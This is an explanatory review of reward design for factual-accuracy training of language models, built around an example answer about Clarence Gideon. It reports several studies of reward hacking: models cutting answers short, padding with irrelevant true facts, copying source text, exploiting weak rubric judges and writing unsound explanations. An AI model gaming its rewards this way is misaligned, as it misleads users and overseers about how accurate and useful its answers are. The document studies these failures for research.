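> Clarence Earl Gideon came from Missouri. Florida tried him for breaking into a poolroom. Abe Fortas argued his case in the Supreme Court. The Court ruled for him in 1963. The jury at his retrial deliberated for two days. He died in 1975.

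The first four sentences are true. The last two are false, because the jury took about an hour and Gideon died in 1972. If the splitter extracts one claim from each sentence, the answer scores 4/6.

| Change to the answer | Supported claims | All checked claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Drop the last two sentences | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Add four safe facts, such as "Missouri is a US state" | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
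| Replace the jury sentence with "The retrial could have gone either way" | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

Dropping the two false sentences improves this answer, but a model often can't tell which of its harder facts are wrong. Adding a claim that has a probability $q$ of passing raises the expected score only if

$$q > \frac{S}{T}$$

When 90% of an answer's claims already pass, adding a fact that the model gets right 85% of the time lowers the expected score. As accuracy improves, the reward therefore encourages the model to leave out more true facts that it is unsure of.

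The safe facts leave both errors in place. The remark about the retrial is worse because it misleads the reader about a case that the jury decided in an hour, and the splitter would probably skip it as an opinion. It replaces a checked error with an unchecked one, so the displacement ratio is 1.

Models learn to say less when they are rewarded for factual accuracy. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often reduced their errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. The answers got longer again when the models were rewarded for making as many claims as the original model did. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the measured rate of factual errors fell during training largely because the outputs got shorter and contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

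### Rewarding accuracy, detail and relevance

Another problem is padding with correct facts that don't answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a model, asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

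To discourage both short answers and padding, they combined three terms:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu W$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance.

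They trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. In the first, the model imitated the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The second stage was reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

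| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Accuracy | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

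Rewarding only accuracy made the answers less relevant but not less detailed. The 1 added to $T$ probably helps explain why detail didn't drop. With no false claims, an answer with one true claim earns 0.5 and an answer with thirty earns 0.97, so longer answers have an advantage. Adding the detail term without the relevance term encouraged general statements that had little to do with the question. The researchers chose the version rewarded for accuracy and relevance as their main model.

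Unsupported claims fell in every version, so the reward didn't simply move errors from one checked claim to another. But these counts cover only the claims the splitter lists. GPT-4o judged whole answers, including opinions and explanations, but combined relevance, style and accuracy in a single verdict. A fall from 50% to 43.5% could mean that unchecked remarks became less accurate or just that the answers were less useful. The study had no human evaluation.

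Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others. Their first run left out the relevance term, and accuracy on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. The original study included that term and reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. A second run with the relevance term gave similar results to the first. Both runs used about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so they are weak evidence against the published result. Amatya and colleagues also trained the same model with each of the five methods and tested it on common benchmarks. None of the methods substantially improved its factual accuracy.

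They also found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which they describe as reward hacking. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with this reward, the lowest share among the methods that produced long answers. Evidently, the reward allowed padding but did not make it more common in this short run.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. A program retrieves passages from web pages related to the question, and a language model compares them with the entire answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

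They trained two Qwen3 models with this reward and, for comparison, with VeriScore's claim-by-claim score. They measured the share of unsupported claims in long answers and tested general usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests.

| Model | Reward | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 66.2% | 41.7 |
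| Qwen3-4B | Claim by claim | 46.9% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | All or nothing | 37.7% | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claim by claim | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 |

For the smaller model, the all-or-nothing reward cut the rate of unsupported claims by 43.0%, and the claim-by-claim score cut it by 29.1%. For the larger model, the cuts were closer, at 39% and 34%, but the claim-by-claim score reduced general usefulness much more than the all-or-nothing reward did. The researchers describe the claim-by-claim score without a relevance term, so it probably wasn't the full three-part reward.

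After all-or-nothing training, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model mostly left out wrong or unsupported claims, which fell from about 21 to 5.

The two rewards differ most in how padding affects them. Adding four safe facts to the answer about Gideon raises its claim-by-claim score from 0.67 to 0.80, but its all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 because both errors remain. An answer with no errors already earns 1, so safe facts can't raise its reward either. The verifier also reads the whole answer, so it could reject the misleading remark about the retrial, which a claim splitter would skip.

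The all-or-nothing reward still leaves an incentive to say less, and can even strengthen it. If each claim is independently right 95% of the time, an answer with six claims has a 74% chance of containing no errors, while one with thirty has only a 21% chance. The claim-by-claim score would average 95% for both. The usual penalty for moving far from its original behaviour prevents the model from shortening everything. When the researchers weakened this penalty to a third of its usual strength in one test, the model gave very short, uninformative answers.

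Searching only for contradictions could also push errors into claims that the search can't catch. A false detail passes if none of the retrieved passages mentions it, so a model could learn to invent facts too obscure to contradict. The final evaluation would have detected this because it counted every unsupported claim as an error, even if no passage contradicted it. Unsupported claims became much rarer, which is good evidence that the model didn't learn to do this.

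The researchers also tested parts of the design separately. Giving VeriScore a pass mark of 50% still made the answers less useful. Rewarding the model for the share of its claims that were not contradicted led it to add correct but less relevant statements. Having the verifier rate each answer from 0 to 10 led the model to favour styles that the verifier scored highly. So the advantage seems to come from judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit.

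These results show that using a checker as a training reward doesn't always push errors into unchecked claims. The model made fewer errors on claims that the reward could let through, kept its correct claims, and maintained its average scores on mathematics, coding and other general tests. But the study didn't count errors in opinions or explanations.

### A check on names alone

A much cruder checker also improved things it couldn't check. In *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a small model to pick two names or terms from each sentence, then counted how often the pair appeared near each other in Wikipedia. The reward increased with the count.

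This check ignores how the two entities are related. "Abe Fortas prosecuted Gideon" scores the same as "Abe Fortas defended Gideon", though only the second is true. Co-occurrence is still a useful clue. In a set of 700 human-labelled sentences, 23% of those whose pair never appeared together were correct, compared with 81% of those whose pair appeared together at least 20 times.

The full method also rewards correct answers, but in one experiment Llama 3.1 8B received rewards only for co-occurrence and for using the required format. Its accuracy still rose from 71.9% to 76.1% on TriviaQA and from 28.9% to 31.7% on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Accuracy also rose on two other benchmarks and fell slightly on a fifth.

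This looks like spillover, since no part of the reward tested whether an answer was right. Some of the gain may have come from the format reward, which makes answers easier for the grading program to find. Fan and colleagues also didn't count how often the sentences used the right names but stated a false relationship between them.

A small change to the rule, making the reward for a sentence depend on its least common pair, led a smaller Llama model to write answers that were less accurate and about a quarter as long as those it wrote under the standard rule.

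### Copying instead of writing

When a model answers from supplied documents, it has another easy way to raise its score. A sentence copied from a document nearly always passes a test of whether the document supports it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, report that human annotators found 1.9% of copied sentences unsupported in one dataset, compared with 12.2% of those that models had written themselves. They express the score as

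$$R = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the documents support. With the human figures, a model that goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying 70% gains about three points without writing anything more accurately.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers.

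| Training | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for changing too much | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Penalising copying led the model to refuse most questions and to write more empty sentences. These are sentences that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

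This experiment comes closest to measuring whether errors move into the sentences a model writes itself, and they generally didn't. Across four models and five question sets, every standard method lowered the typical error rate of these sentences. But a model can lower that rate by leaving out its riskiest sentences, and most of these models also copied more, wrote less or wrote less informative sentences.

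Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if the model had written it itself, it added information beyond the question, and the documents supported it. They also compared each sentence with the others sampled for the same question instead of giving every sentence in an answer the same credit. In the typical case, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two language models judged the answers about as good overall as the original model's.

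### Rewards based on a list of criteria

Many developers now reward long answers with rubrics, lists of criteria written for each question. A medical rubric might give points for naming three symptoms and for advising the reader to see a doctor. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint.

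| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted statements that were on topic but didn't meet the criterion.

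The researchers also measured qualities that the rubrics mostly left out. After training a model on medical questions with the strong judge, they had the panel of three models compare its answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers had changed.

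| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A score of 5 on the factual correctness scale means one or two false claims, and a score of 3 means three or four. The 0.85-point drop therefore suggests roughly one more false claim per answer.

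The rubrics explain much of the rise in incorrect claims. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims. The proportion of incorrect claims was almost unrelated to the rubric score, so errors seem to have increased mainly because the model made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable.

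These results are probably an example of displacement, because displacement depends on the number of unchecked errors, not their rate. The reward encouraged longer answers but gave little weight to whether the extra claims were true. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the researchers ran each setup once and had no comparison model trained for as long without a rubric.

When the rubrics were used with a stronger judge, the overall rating fell less, but it still fell. In medicine, it dropped by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one, with GPT-5.4 used for both comparisons. In science, it dropped by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

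### Opinions, causes and inferences

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted errors in opinions, causal explanations or inferences before and after training a model for factual accuracy. Pham and colleagues checked whole sentences, including any explanations, but didn't report explanations separately. In the rubric experiment, the panel rated the factual correctness of whole answers and didn't separate these kinds of claim either.

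There is some evidence that explanations can go wrong while a checked result improves. In the content-moderation experiment, models learned to write plausible explanations for the correct label even when the explanations made no sense or didn't follow the moderation policy. This resembles unsound reasoning that leads to a correct final answer in mathematics. However, the finding doesn't include a count of faulty explanations before and after training.

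True statements can also combine into a false account. An answer could correctly state that a jury acquitted Gideon and that the Supreme Court ruled in his case, but put the acquittal first, as if the Court had reviewed it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) proposes a score that checks the order of events as well as each fact. That score would catch this mistake but not a false explanation of why the jury acquitted him.
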